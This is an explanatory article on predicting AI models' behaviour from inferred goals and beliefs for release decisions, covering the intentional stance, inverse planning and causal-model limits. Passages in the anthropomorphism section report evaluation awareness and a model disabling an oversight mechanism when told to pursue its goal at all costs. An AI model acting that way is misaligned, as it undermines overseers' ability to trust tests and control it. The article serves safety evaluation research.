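# Predicting AI behaviour from inferred goals and beliefs to decide on release

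## What it means to predict an agent by its goals and beliefs

Predicting an agent by its goals and beliefs means working out what it is trying to achieve and what it takes to be true, then asking what anyone with that aim and that information would do next. People do this with one another constantly, mostly without noticing. AI developers have a more pressing reason to do it, because they want to know before releasing a model how it will behave in situations nobody has tried.

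An agent here is any system that chooses actions in an environment and that an observer can describe as pursuing something. Its goal is whatever it acts as if it is trying to bring about, and its beliefs are whatever it acts as if it takes to be true, with more or less confidence. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) shows why a prediction needs both, using the example of a drone that delivers pizza. If the drone's map marks a highway as the customer's address, it will set the pizza down in traffic, and an observer who knew only its harmless goal would have wrongly judged it safe.

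### The chess computer and the three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this method its usual name, the intentional stance. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined a person playing chess against a computer and asked how that person might predict the computer's next move.

One way to predict a chess computer's move is to trace the machine's electrical state forward by the laws of nature until it prints the move. Dennett called this the physical stance. It is the only stance from which anyone can foresee a breakdown, such as what flood water will do to the circuits. It would work for chess in principle, but there are far too many variables for it to be feasible. A player who knows the program can instead take the design stance, ignoring the hardware and following the instructions step by step. That prediction holds as long as nothing malfunctions. But in 1971 Dennett already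 thought that the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

The player's remaining option is the intentional stance. The player works out the most rational move given the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), its constraints (the rules and the position) and its information, including any misinformation, and predicts that the machine will make that move. The player doesn't need to know anything about the code, but must also assume that the machine works as designed and that the design is good. Dennett acknowledged that this makes the prediction precarious. The player may be wrong about what information the machine has, there may be no single best move given its goals, or the player may be too weak at chess to find it. A flaw in the program can also cause a blunder that the player could not have predicted by reasoning about the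 machine's goals.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the procedure in order:

1. Decide to treat the object as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

The observer starts each step with a default assumption. For beliefs, the observer assumes that the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. Attributing a false belief requires a specific explanation of how the agent acquired it. For desires, the observer starts with the obvious ones, which for people include survival, food and comfort. For rationality, the observer assumes perfection and revises downward as mistakes appear. The observer can seldom predict a single action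 this way, but narrowing the options is already useful. In a typical chess position, for example, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit.

These defaults fit an AI model badly. Natural selection gives an observer some reason to expect that a mouse wants cheese and fears cats, but a model's goals come from its training, and there is no standard list of what a model ought to want. The observer therefore has to estimate the model's goals and beliefs from its behaviour. One method is inverse planning, which looks for the goals and beliefs that would lead a planner to produce the observed actions.

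### Acting as if, and having a mind

Dennett thought it misplaced to ask whether a chess computer really wants to win when the aim is to predict its moves. An opponent can speak of the computer's beliefs or of its "belief-analogues" and reach the same prediction. Saying that a system behaves as if it has a goal describes its behaviour and leaves open whether it has any experience. Other work addresses that question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, holds that human-like language is not sufficient evidence of consciousness, but that nobody has shown artificial consciousness to be impossible.

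Reinforcement learning provides an example of a goal that exists only in the as-if sense. Developers train an agent by scoring its actions with a number called the reward. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, point out that an agent that does all its learning before deployment then runs with fixed parameters and receives no reward. They call its utility "a kind of fiction", but still expect it to predict the agent's behaviour well, because the agent keeps acting as if it were optimising the reward it had in training. Levine is more guarded, noting that agents trained on a reward often pursue something else once the environment changes. Their disagreement is about which goal to ascribe to the agent and doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness.

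Interpretationism makes a stronger claim than the as-if reading. It holds that there is no fact about whether a system has beliefs and desires beyond the success of predictions that attribute them to it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes Goldstein and Lederman's definition, on which a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. The rival view treats a belief as an internal condition, rather like a viral infection, that outsiders can only guess at. Dennett drew on both views, arguing that belief is perfectly objective but that an observer can discern it only by using the intentional stance. Observers can choose whether to take the stance, but their choice doesn't affect whether it would work.

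An obvious worry is that this lets us ascribe beliefs to almost anything. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett's answer was that everyone already knew this and tailored the beliefs to fit, so the ascription added no predictive power. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives the worry a mathematical form. It models a system as something that takes in sensor readings and puts out actions. A goal and a set of beliefs are a permissible interpretation of the system if its behaviour is the best way to reach that goal in the world it supposedly believes it is in. The paper proves that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though possibly a trivial one, and generally has many. Describing an AI model as having a goal is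 therefore informative only when the description predicts something that the observer did not build into it.

Some philosophers also want to examine a model's internals. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether a language model has internal representations of the world and whether it has dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation.

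A developer deciding on a release can stay neutral about most of this, but not about how the system works inside. Dennett observed that a successful intentional prediction neither confirms nor refutes a particular account of those internal workings. A long run of correct predictions is therefore compatible with many different mechanisms, some of which may produce quite different behaviour in situations nobody has observed.

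### From observed behaviour to a release decision

Evaluators who use inferred goals in a release decision take four steps. They observe how the AI behaves, infer its goals and beliefs, predict what it will do in a new situation, and decide whether to release it. A dog owner takes the same steps when she decides whether to let a new dog off the lead. For two weeks the dog has stayed close to her in a fenced garden. She infers that it wants to be near her, predicts that it will stay close in the park, and unclips the lead.

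Her observations may already be misleading, because she has only seen the dog while standing in the garden. The neighbour could have told her that it digs under the fence whenever she goes indoors.

Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour can fail because different goals can produce the same behaviour. A dog that stays with its owner in a garden may want her company or the biscuits in her pocket. Beliefs make the inference harder, since the dog may have stayed only because it believed it couldn't get past the fence. Dennett gives a human example, in which a man standing under a tree shows that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and shows that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Levine reports that, without further assumptions, behaviour alone cannot determine both an agent's goal and its beliefs, even in principle.

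Suppose she is right that the dog wants her company. The park is beside a road, and the dog has never encountered a car. It will run across the road to her because it doesn't know that this is dangerous. Her prediction fails because of a shift, a difference between the place where she observed the dog and the place where she lets it loose.

Even a good prediction may not settle whether she should let the dog off the lead. If the dog stays close on 49 walks out of 50, that may be enough in an enclosed field but far too little next to heavy traffic. She could also use a long lead, wait a month, or keep the dog on the short lead for good.

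A developer deciding whether to release an AI model has a similar range of options. It can release the model to everyone, limit who may use it and for what, delay it, or withhold it. Using the model inside the company also counts as a release, because a model with access to the company's own systems can do damage there before any customer uses it. How good the prediction has to be depends on which option it is meant to support and how bad a mistake would be.

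A model can pass thorough tests and still do harm many times after release. This is the problem with relying on tests alone, although that would be simpler than inferring the model's goals and beliefs. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 100,000 requests, and the developer tests it on 10,000 requests of exactly the kind that users will send. The chance that the tests find no harmful behaviour is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90 per cent. If users then send ten million requests, the developer should expect about a hundred harmful cases.

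The tests are rarely of exactly that kind. Levine describes a hypothetical tool for proving inequalities that passes its final test because the test problems reuse the forms and substitutions of the training problems. The tool then turns out to be unreliable on boundary cases such as zero denominators. Agents that work on their own for a long time are even harder to test, because each action changes the situation the agent faces next, and no tester can list every situation that might come up. By May 2026, according to Levine, AI systems could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person around sixteen hours.

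*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers showed models a transcript and asked whether it came from an evaluation. The models distinguished evaluations from real conversations with high sensitivity. A model with this ability, called evaluation awareness, may behave well in a test because it is being tested. Knowing the model's goals would help the developer judge whether to expect the same behaviour elsewhere. But the developer has to infer those goals from behaviour, and much of the available behaviour comes from tests.

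### The objection from anthropomorphism

Many researchers distrust talk of goals and beliefs when the agent is a language model. For most of history only people produced fluent, responsive language, and *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that humans therefore infer a mind from fluent language as a rule of thumb. A language model's fluency prompts this inference whether or not the model has a mind.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives the best-known form of the objection to attributing beliefs to language models. Saying that a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed is harmless, because nobody then expects it to do better next time. With language models, people forget that such phrases are shorthand. Shanahan compares a man called Bob with BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model. Alice asks both which country lies south of Rwanda, and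 both answer Burundi. Bob understands that Alice is asking and why, and if she doubts him he can look at a map or argue the point. The model inside BOT computes which words are likely to follow the question. BOT is not aware of Alice and cannot check its answer against the world. The intentional stance allows Alice to say in passing that BOT "knew" the answer, but in Shanahan's view BOT does not, properly speaking, have beliefs.

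This argument was about simple dialogue systems, and Shanahan expressly left open the possibility that a system built on a language model could have beliefs. BOT lacked contact with a reality outside its text. An agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and corrects the program has at least some such contact, so the argument seems weaker against the agents of 2026 than against BOT. It still applies to anyone who attributes Bob's motives to a model because the model produces Bob's sentences. A later essay, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), mentions treating what the model says as role play as one way to keep using mental words more safely.

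Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, are more worried about research methods. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The researchers were enchanted, and they collected anecdotes but ran few controls. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace documented every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. In his famous sixteen-sign "sentence", Nim was repeatedly asking for an orange. Terrace proposed that the animals had learned that a flurry of signs brought treats sooner.

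Summerfield and colleagues take the risk of scheming seriously and therefore want better evidence about it. They want researchers to use control conditions and explicit theories, and to drop mental language that the evidence does not warrant. They also insist on separating what a model can do (capability) from what it tends to do when it has the opportunity (propensity). A model that deceives on instruction has shown only the capability. In one experiment they review, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", and it then sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. Someone who hears only that the model disabled the mechanism will ascribe a different goal to it than someone who has also read the instruction.

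Terrace's simpler explanation still attributes a goal and a belief to Nim, who wanted the orange and expected signing to produce it. This explanation beat the richer one because it fitted the whole record and made a different prediction, that Nim's apt signs should largely disappear without his trainers' cues. The objection can be answered in the same way. Observers can check whether each goal or belief they attribute to a language model improves prediction over simpler alternatives, without settling whether mental words suit such models in general.

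Smolin and Wilder have run such a check for beliefs. They asked a model many differently worded questions about the same uncertain case, such as whether to test a particular patient for kidney disease. From some of the answers they estimated a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. A sufficiently flexible formula could make one number encode any behaviour, which is the same problem as with the lectern. They therefore required the probability of choosing an action to change steadily in one direction as the belief grows stronger, as it should if the number represents a belief. The predictions were good for the most capable models and much poorer for weaker ones, so saying "it believes the patient is ill" is useful for some language models and close to useless for others. However, the experiments dealt with beliefs about yes-or-no questions, and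 a goal that an agent pursues over many steps is harder to identify.

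## Inferring a goal from a path

An agent's steps towards a goal give more evidence about that goal than a single answer does, because each step either fits a supposed goal or counts against it. In inverse planning, the observer lists the goals the agent might have, calculates how likely each observed step would be under each goal, and gives more credence to the goals that made the steps likely. Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to find a reward function, the scoring rule that the agent's choices appear to maximise, though in practice the two names overlap.

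### From steps to a goal and back

Suppose an agent stands on a line with goal A at the left end and goal B at the right end. An observer knows the agent is heading for one of them but not which, so gives each a prior probability of 0.5.

The observer then needs a planner, a rule that turns a goal into a probability for each action. A planner that always took the best action would be too strict, since a single stray step would rule a goal out for good. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used the Boltzmann rule (also known as softmax), under which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

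P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The value of an action is how well the agent can expect to do, measured by that goal, if it takes the action. The parameter β (beta) measures how reliably the agent chooses better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action. A negative β means the agent tends to choose worse actions.

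On the line, let a step towards the goal be worth +1 and a step away from it −1. With β = 1, an agent steps towards A with probability 0.881 if its goal is A and 0.119 if its goal is B. The observer sees two steps towards A, which have a joint probability of 0.881², or 0.776, if the goal is A and 0.119², or 0.014, if it is B. Bayes's rule multiplies each figure by the prior probability of that goal and rescales the results to add up to one. The priors are equal here, so the posterior probability of A is 0.776 ÷ (0.776 + 0.014), or 0.98.

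To predict the next step, the observer averages over both goals, weighting each by its new probability: 0.982 × 0.881 + 0.018 × 0.119 = 0.87. The observer is less sure of the step than of the goal because even an agent whose goal is A steps the wrong way about one time in eight.

These figures depend heavily on β. If β is 0.2, the same two steps imply a probability of only 0.69 that the goal is A, and a probability of 0.54 that the next step will be towards A.

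We can't infer β from the steps alone, either. An agent with goal B and β = −1 wants to reach B but tends to pick the worse action, so it steps towards A with probability 0.881, the same as an agent with goal A and β = 1. Observing more steps on this line won't distinguish the two. If A is removed, however, the agent that wanted A has no reason to prefer either direction, while the agent that wants B still tends to walk away from it.

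### How people read a path

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether people infer goals in this way. They had proposed the method in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), where they also used inferred goals to predict what an agent would do when obstacles changed. In the first experiment of 2009, sixteen people watched 99 animations of a dot moving across a grid towards one of three letters, with a wall in the way. The experimenters told them the dots were intelligent aliens that could not pass through walls. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each letter was to be the alien's goal.

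In some animations the wall had a gap. If the alien walked around the wall when it could have cut through the gap to B, it was probably not going to B. If the wall was solid, the same detour was no evidence against B, because there was no shorter way. Participants' judgments reflected this distinction, and so did the planner's output. The planner penalizes every step, so the alien tends to take the shortest route.

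Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models. The first assumed a single fixed goal, the second let the goal change partway, and the third allowed one stop before the final goal. The fourth was a crude rule that picked whichever letter the most recent step pointed to.

| Model | Correlation with ratings made during the path | Correlation with ratings made afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
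| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| One stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Most recent step only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The right-hand column comes from a second experiment, in which participants saw the whole path and then judged what the alien had in mind at an earlier point.

The crude rule did nearly as well as the best planning model, because on most paths the last step already pointed at the goal. The two differed on a small group of paths where the last few steps led equally towards A and B but the dot had earlier gone around a wall with a gap. On these paths, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the crude rule gave them about equal ratings. A high average fit is therefore weak evidence for a theory of an agent's goals if the test contains few situations in which rival theories make different predictions.

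The fixed-goal model fitted the ratings made during the path best at β = 0.5, and the changing-goal model at β = 2. The fixed-goal model needed the lower value because it could explain a change of direction only as noise. An observer whose list of goals is too short will make the same mistake and conclude that an agent is erratic when it is pursuing a goal the observer hasn't thought of.

All these correlations measure agreement with human judgement. They support inverse planning as a theory of how people interpret movement, but they are much weaker evidence about whether those interpretations are right.

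### False beliefs and odd desires

The alien study assumed the agent could see the whole grid, so its beliefs were always true. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, dropped that assumption. In their main example, a student leaves his office to get lunch from a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck. The campus has only two parking spots for the three trucks. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and buys Korean food.

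People who watch this path conclude that he wanted Mexican food most, Korean next and Lebanese least, even though the Mexican truck appears nowhere in the scene. They also conclude that he had thought it was probably behind the building.

The model reaches the same conclusion by considering beliefs and desires in pairs. For each pair, it calculates what the student would see from each position, how this would change his beliefs, and how likely his next step would then be under the Boltzmann rule. It then uses Bayes's rule to compare the pairs. Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 versions of the scene. The model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For a version that gave the student perfect knowledge of the campus, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. That version can't make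 sense of the student's detour, because he would already know which truck is behind the building.

Cues from the student's movement alone predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model (0.77) but were clearly worse at predicting the desire ratings (0.62). The researchers left out five scenes in which no rational student would have taken the path shown. That is reasonable in a study of how people interpret rational behaviour, but someone predicting a real agent cannot discard the cases where it behaves strangely.

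The student's path could also be explained without a false belief. He might have known all along that the Lebanese truck was there and liked to walk around the building before eating Korean food. This odd desire, combined with a true belief, fits every step. The model excludes this explanation because the only desires it includes are preferences among trucks, and it treats every step as slightly undesirable. These restrictions are sensible for students at lunchtime, but the experimenters chose them rather than inferring them from the path.

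The two explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose the university puts a window in the building, so that the student can see the far spot from his office door. A student who was hoping for Mexican food will check the spot through the window instead of walking there, whereas a student who enjoys the detour will still take it.

### Goals and irrationality

Ng and Russell, two of the founders of inverse reinforcement learning, pointed out in 2000 that different rewards can explain the same behaviour, even when the agent is perfectly rational. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything fits whatever the agent does, because it makes all behaviour optimal. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, changes no choice. It matters more in cases like the line, where wanting to reach A and wanting to get away from B produce the same steps. Armstrong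 and Mindermann write in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that an observer can resolve this more serious ambiguity by watching a rational agent in enough different environments.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider a further ambiguity, which arises when an agent may be irrational in unknown ways. They describe the agent by a reward function and a planner. The planner, which contains all the agent's skill and biases, turns the reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what to do in each situation. The observer knows the policy perfectly and wants to work out the planner and reward function from it. The observer can't do this without further assumptions, because for any reward function there is some planner that would turn it into the observed policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

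The usual remedy is Occam's razor. Among all the pairs that fit, prefer the simplest, where the complexity of a pair is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But several absurd pairs are scarcely more complex than the policy:

- an agent that wants nothing and carries out the policy regardless
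- an agent that gets a reward for doing exactly what the policy prescribes, and takes whichever action pays most at once
- an agent that gets a penalty for doing what the policy prescribes, and always takes the action that pays least

Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible pair of goal and planner from a pair with the opposite goal and a planner that minimises where the original maximised. The second pair produces identical behaviour, and describing it takes only two extra minus signs.

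The paper argues that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, but it offers no proof and labels the claim a conjecture. An accurate account of human irrationality would need a great deal of detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Much of that detail does not follow from the policy alone. The formal results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could contrive one in which the sensible pair has the shortest description.

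The theorem is less damaging to prediction than it first appears. An observer who knows the complete policy can already predict every action in that environment, and all the pairs agree about it. The ambiguity chiefly hurts someone who wants to act on the agent's behalf and needs to know what it actually wants. It hurts a predictor when something changes, and how much depends on what changes. The line shows this for three agents that all step left, towards A, with the same probability:

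| Agent | Steps left, A and B present | Steps left, A removed | Steps left, A and B present, β changed to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants A, β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Wants B, β = −1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Wants to be far from A, β = −1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The agents in the top and bottom rows are mirror images of each other, and moving or removing the goals will never reveal which is which. Their behaviour differs only if the planning improves while the goal stays the same. Something like this could happen when a developer gives an AI agent more time to reason, although a planner as perverse as β = −1 is an extreme case.

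### Adding assumptions and environments

People often agree when they judge one another's aims and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they recommend looking for the smallest set that would be enough to infer goals, rather than concluding that inferring goals is impossible. One such assumption is that β is positive, which on the line rules out both of the agents that plan backwards.

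Assuming a positive β is also risky, because the Boltzmann rule treats mistakes as random and people's mistakes are often systematic. If someone takes the same wrong turning every evening, we would infer under this rule that they want to go there. Researchers have therefore built specific biases into the planner, such as short-sightedness or a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and estimated them together with the preferences. This helps only with the biases they include.

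The other common reply is to observe the agent in several environments. The mirror image shows that this alone doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, but it becomes useful once the observer has restricted the planner. If the observer assumes that β has a fixed positive value, then moving A and B around the line will distinguish an agent that wants A from one that wants to avoid B. Every such inference depends partly on the assumption about rationality, so a prediction for a new environment is only as reliable as that assumption.

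### When a goal is worth attributing

So far the observer has assumed that the agent has a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes's rule to infer whether a system has one. It compares describing the system as a device, which follows a table of reactions to its inputs, with describing it as an agent, which acts to achieve a goal but makes occasional mistakes. Both descriptions start with equal probability, and the one that makes the observed behaviour more likely becomes more probable.

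A falling stone is easy to treat as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The neural network that proposed moves for the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but it is simpler to describe by a goal, because "it wants to win" is very short and a mechanical description is a huge list of numbers.

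Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device description used the triangle's last move and the contents of the square ahead, and the agent description allowed four goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the method favoured the agent description by about 940 to 1. It also favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. It overwhelmingly favoured the device description for a triangle that ran in circles and for one that followed the walls, even though a person might say that the second triangle wanted to avoid the walls.

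On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent description did worse than the device description with a single fixed goal, but much better once the researchers allowed the goal to change. The result depends on which goals and reactions the observer includes, so the paper calls the probability subjective. The comparison still lets an observer calculate whether attributing a goal adds predictive power, which it did not for Dennett's lectern.

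### Behaviour as a script

A rival approach is designed to predict behaviour without inferring goals. A driver can predict what a pedestrian will do at a crossing by knowing that people wait for the green light and then walk, without knowing where the pedestrian is going. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, with a method called ROTE. A language model reads a record of an agent's actions and writes many short Python programs that might have produced them. ROTE then uses Bayes's rule to give more weight to programs that match the record, allowing for some error. It predicts the next action by running the most probable programs and combining their outputs.

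In the paper's illustration, a household robot picks up a toy. It might be tidying toys into the bedroom or putting them on chairs in the living room, and programs for both goals remain plausible until the robot puts the toy on a chair. A program that moves toys to chairs then becomes much more plausible than the others.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world and a simulator of household robots. They compared it with a network trained to imitate the agent, a language model that guessed the next action directly, and a form of inverse planning in which a language model proposes the goals and beliefs. They report that ROTE was up to 50 per cent more accurate than these methods, and that it predicted human players' moves in the grid world about as well as other people did.

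The grid-world result calls for some caution because the researchers programmed the artificial agents as small sets of rules, the kind of program ROTE searches for. The household robots are a fairer test because language models controlled them, but ROTE only had to predict which high-level tool the robot would use next.

A script can also contain a goal, as with some of the grid-world agents, which used a search algorithm to find every green block on the map. Such a program may be indistinguishable from one that records only a route until the surroundings change. If someone builds a wall across the route, the program that records only the route will walk into it, while the one that searches for green blocks will find a way around.

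### Letting a language model propose the goals

A researcher can list the candidate goals by hand for three food trucks, but not for an assistant that millions of people use for different things. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) used a language model to propose possible preferences and estimate how likely each action would be under each of them. They then applied Bayes's rule to these estimates with ordinary arithmetic.

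Their first study is a variation on the food-truck scenario. A diner can choose among Chinese, Mexican and Japanese restaurants in different rooms, but can't tell from the starting room whether the Japanese one is open. The diner walks far enough to see it, then turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the path suggests a preference for Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. If it was open, the path fits no strong preference.

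GPT-4o supplied a list of 20 hypotheses, and each method ran ten times on each version. With the Japanese restaurant closed, the combined method gave the expected ranking a probability of 48.4 per cent. GPT-4o gave it 1.2 per cent when asked directly and 11.9 per cent when told to reason step by step. With the restaurant open, the combined method gave that ranking only 0.3 per cent. Two other methods, in which the language model reasoned and reflected over several rounds, raised the probability that the diner preferred Chinese food, the diner's last choice. The crude rule in the alien study produced much the same error because it used only the final step.

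The result concerns one path through one small set of rooms, and the researchers decided which hypotheses counted as correct. Still, Gelpí and colleagues show that explicit arithmetic can correct the poor conclusions that a language model draws from reasonable estimates. But a language model will tend to propose goals that people commonly write about, and an AI agent's training may have given it a goal that nobody would think to write down. If that goal is missing from the list of hypotheses, the arithmetic cannot add it, and Bayes's rule will still divide all the probability among the listed goals.

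## A medical AI and a new patient population

An observer who knows what an agent wants still has to work out what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how much an observer can infer about those beliefs from behaviour alone, and which of the agent's future choices the observer can then predict. They make the task easier by assuming that the observer knows the agent's goal and has unlimited records of what the agent did and what happened next, and that the agent always takes the action its beliefs imply is best.

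The running example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for the same disease. Its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. A patient's blood pressure, which is either high or low, also affects recovery. The AI has given both treatments to many patients and knows exactly how often each one works. The hospital is now considering using it for patients who also take a second drug, which always makes their blood pressure high. The problem is to predict which treatment the AI will choose for these patients.

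### Causal models and grounding

The paper describes both the hospital and the AI's beliefs with structural causal models. Such a model is a list of variables, each with a rule that computes it from other variables and hidden factors. In the example, a hidden factor represents everything unrecorded about a patient, such as fitness and attitudes to health. This factor determines the patient's blood pressure, and together with blood pressure and treatment it determines whether the patient recovers.

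We represent the second drug by replacing the rule for blood pressure with the value "high" and leaving the other rules unchanged. This is an intervention, written do(Z = high), where Z is blood pressure. It differs from looking at patients whose blood pressure happens to be high, because those patients may differ from the others in hidden ways.

One causal model describes how the hospital really works. The AI acts as if the hospital worked according to a second causal model, called the AI's world model, and a belief is any probability that follows from this second model. Bellot and colleagues claim only that a world model exists that fits the AI's behaviour, not that the AI contains anything resembling it.

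An assumption called grounding connects the two models. An AI is grounded in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the true effects there. In symbols, P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d, where V stands for all the recorded variables, P̂ for the AI's beliefs and P for the true probabilities. This is plausible for an AI trained by reinforcement learning in that environment. But grounding only requires the AI to be right about the results of each treatment among the patients it has seen, and it may use the wrong rules to predict those results.

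### Two models that fit the same records

Suppose there are five hidden types of patient, all equally common. The table shows which treatments would cure each type, according to two world models.

| Hidden type | Usual blood pressure | Model A, usual pressure | Model B, usual pressure | Model A, fixed high | Model B, fixed high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | only 1 | only 1 | only 1 | only 1 |
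| 2 | low | only 1 | only 1 | neither | only 0 |
| 3 | low | only 0 | only 0 | only 1 | only 0 |
| 4 | high | both | both | both | both |
| 5 | low | neither | neither | only 1 | only 0 |
| **Recover on treatment 0** | | 40% | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| **Recover on treatment 1** | | 60% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

At the usual blood pressure, the models agree about every type, so they agree about everything the hospital could record. An AI with either model is grounded and will prefer treatment 1 for the original patients.

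Once the second drug keeps blood pressure at the high level, the models recommend opposite treatments. They still agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already high, but disagree about types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has seen those patients with high blood pressure.

In the paper, Model A describes how the hospital really works. An AI that had learned Model B would have a faultless record, but would then give the new patients treatment 0, expecting 80 per cent to recover. Only 20 per cent would recover, although treatment 1 would have cured 80 per cent.

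### What the observer can rule out

The preference gap is how much better the AI expects one decision to turn out than another. Here, it is the share of new patients the AI expects to recover on treatment 1 minus the share on treatment 0. The gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 in Model A and 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 in Model B. The AI chooses treatment 1 when the gap is positive and treatment 0 when it is negative.

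The observer doesn't know which model the AI has, but can calculate the smallest gap that any model fitting the records allows. The patients who already had high blood pressure are 40 per cent of the total. All of them recover on treatment 1 and half of them on treatment 0, which makes 0.4 and 0.2 of all patients. The other 0.6 could respond in any way at all. In the worst case for treatment 1, none of them recover on it and all of them recover on treatment 0:

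smallest gap for 1 over 0 = 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

In the worst case for treatment 0, the unseen patients all recover on treatment 1 and none recover on treatment 0:

smallest gap for 0 over 1 = 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8

The AI might therefore expect treatment 1 to be anything from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better. The records cannot narrow this range, because they fit both Model B, which gives −0.4, and another model that gives 0.8.

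Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because it is worse than the best available one in every model that fits. The AI is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. To rule out a decision d′, the observer needs an alternative d whose gap over d′ is positive even in the worst case:

min Δ(d over d′) > 0, taken over all world models that fit the records

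With only two treatments, ruling out one leaves the other, so weak and strong predictability are equivalent. The medical AI is predictable in neither sense, because both of its worst-case gaps are negative.

### Theorem 1

The paper's first theorem generalises this calculation. Let z be the new condition that the intervention imposes, and let c be the context, meaning whatever the AI observes about a patient before it decides. Y is the result the AI wants, on a scale from 0 to 1. An observer can rule out d′ if and only if some other decision d satisfies

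lowest(d) − highest(d′) > 0

where

lowest(d) = a × s ÷ (s + m)

highest(d′) = (a′ × s′ + m′) ÷ (s′ + m′)

Here s = P_d(c, z) is the share of cases under decision d that had both the context and the new condition, and a is the average of Y among them. The share of cases without the new condition is m = 1 − P_d(z), and their outcomes under that condition are unknown. The symbols a′, s′ and m′ stand for the same quantities under d′. The formula counts every case without the new condition as a failure for d and as a success for d′.

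If the AI observes nothing before it decides, P_d(c, z) is the same as P_d(z) and both denominators equal 1. For a result that is either success (1) or failure (0), the condition becomes

P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_d′(z, Y = 0) > 1

In the medical example the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which gives the bound of −0.4 when we subtract 1.

A further step, which the paper doesn't spell out, shows how demanding this is. The share of cases with condition z and success can't exceed the share with condition z, and the same goes for failure. The observer can therefore rule out a decision only if

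P_d(z) + P_d′(z) > 1

The treatment results can rule out a treatment only if the new condition was already common among the original patients. If the treatment has no effect on blood pressure, more than half of them must have had high blood pressure. In the example only 40 per cent did, and the sum is 0.8, so the results could not have ruled out either treatment, however lopsided they were.

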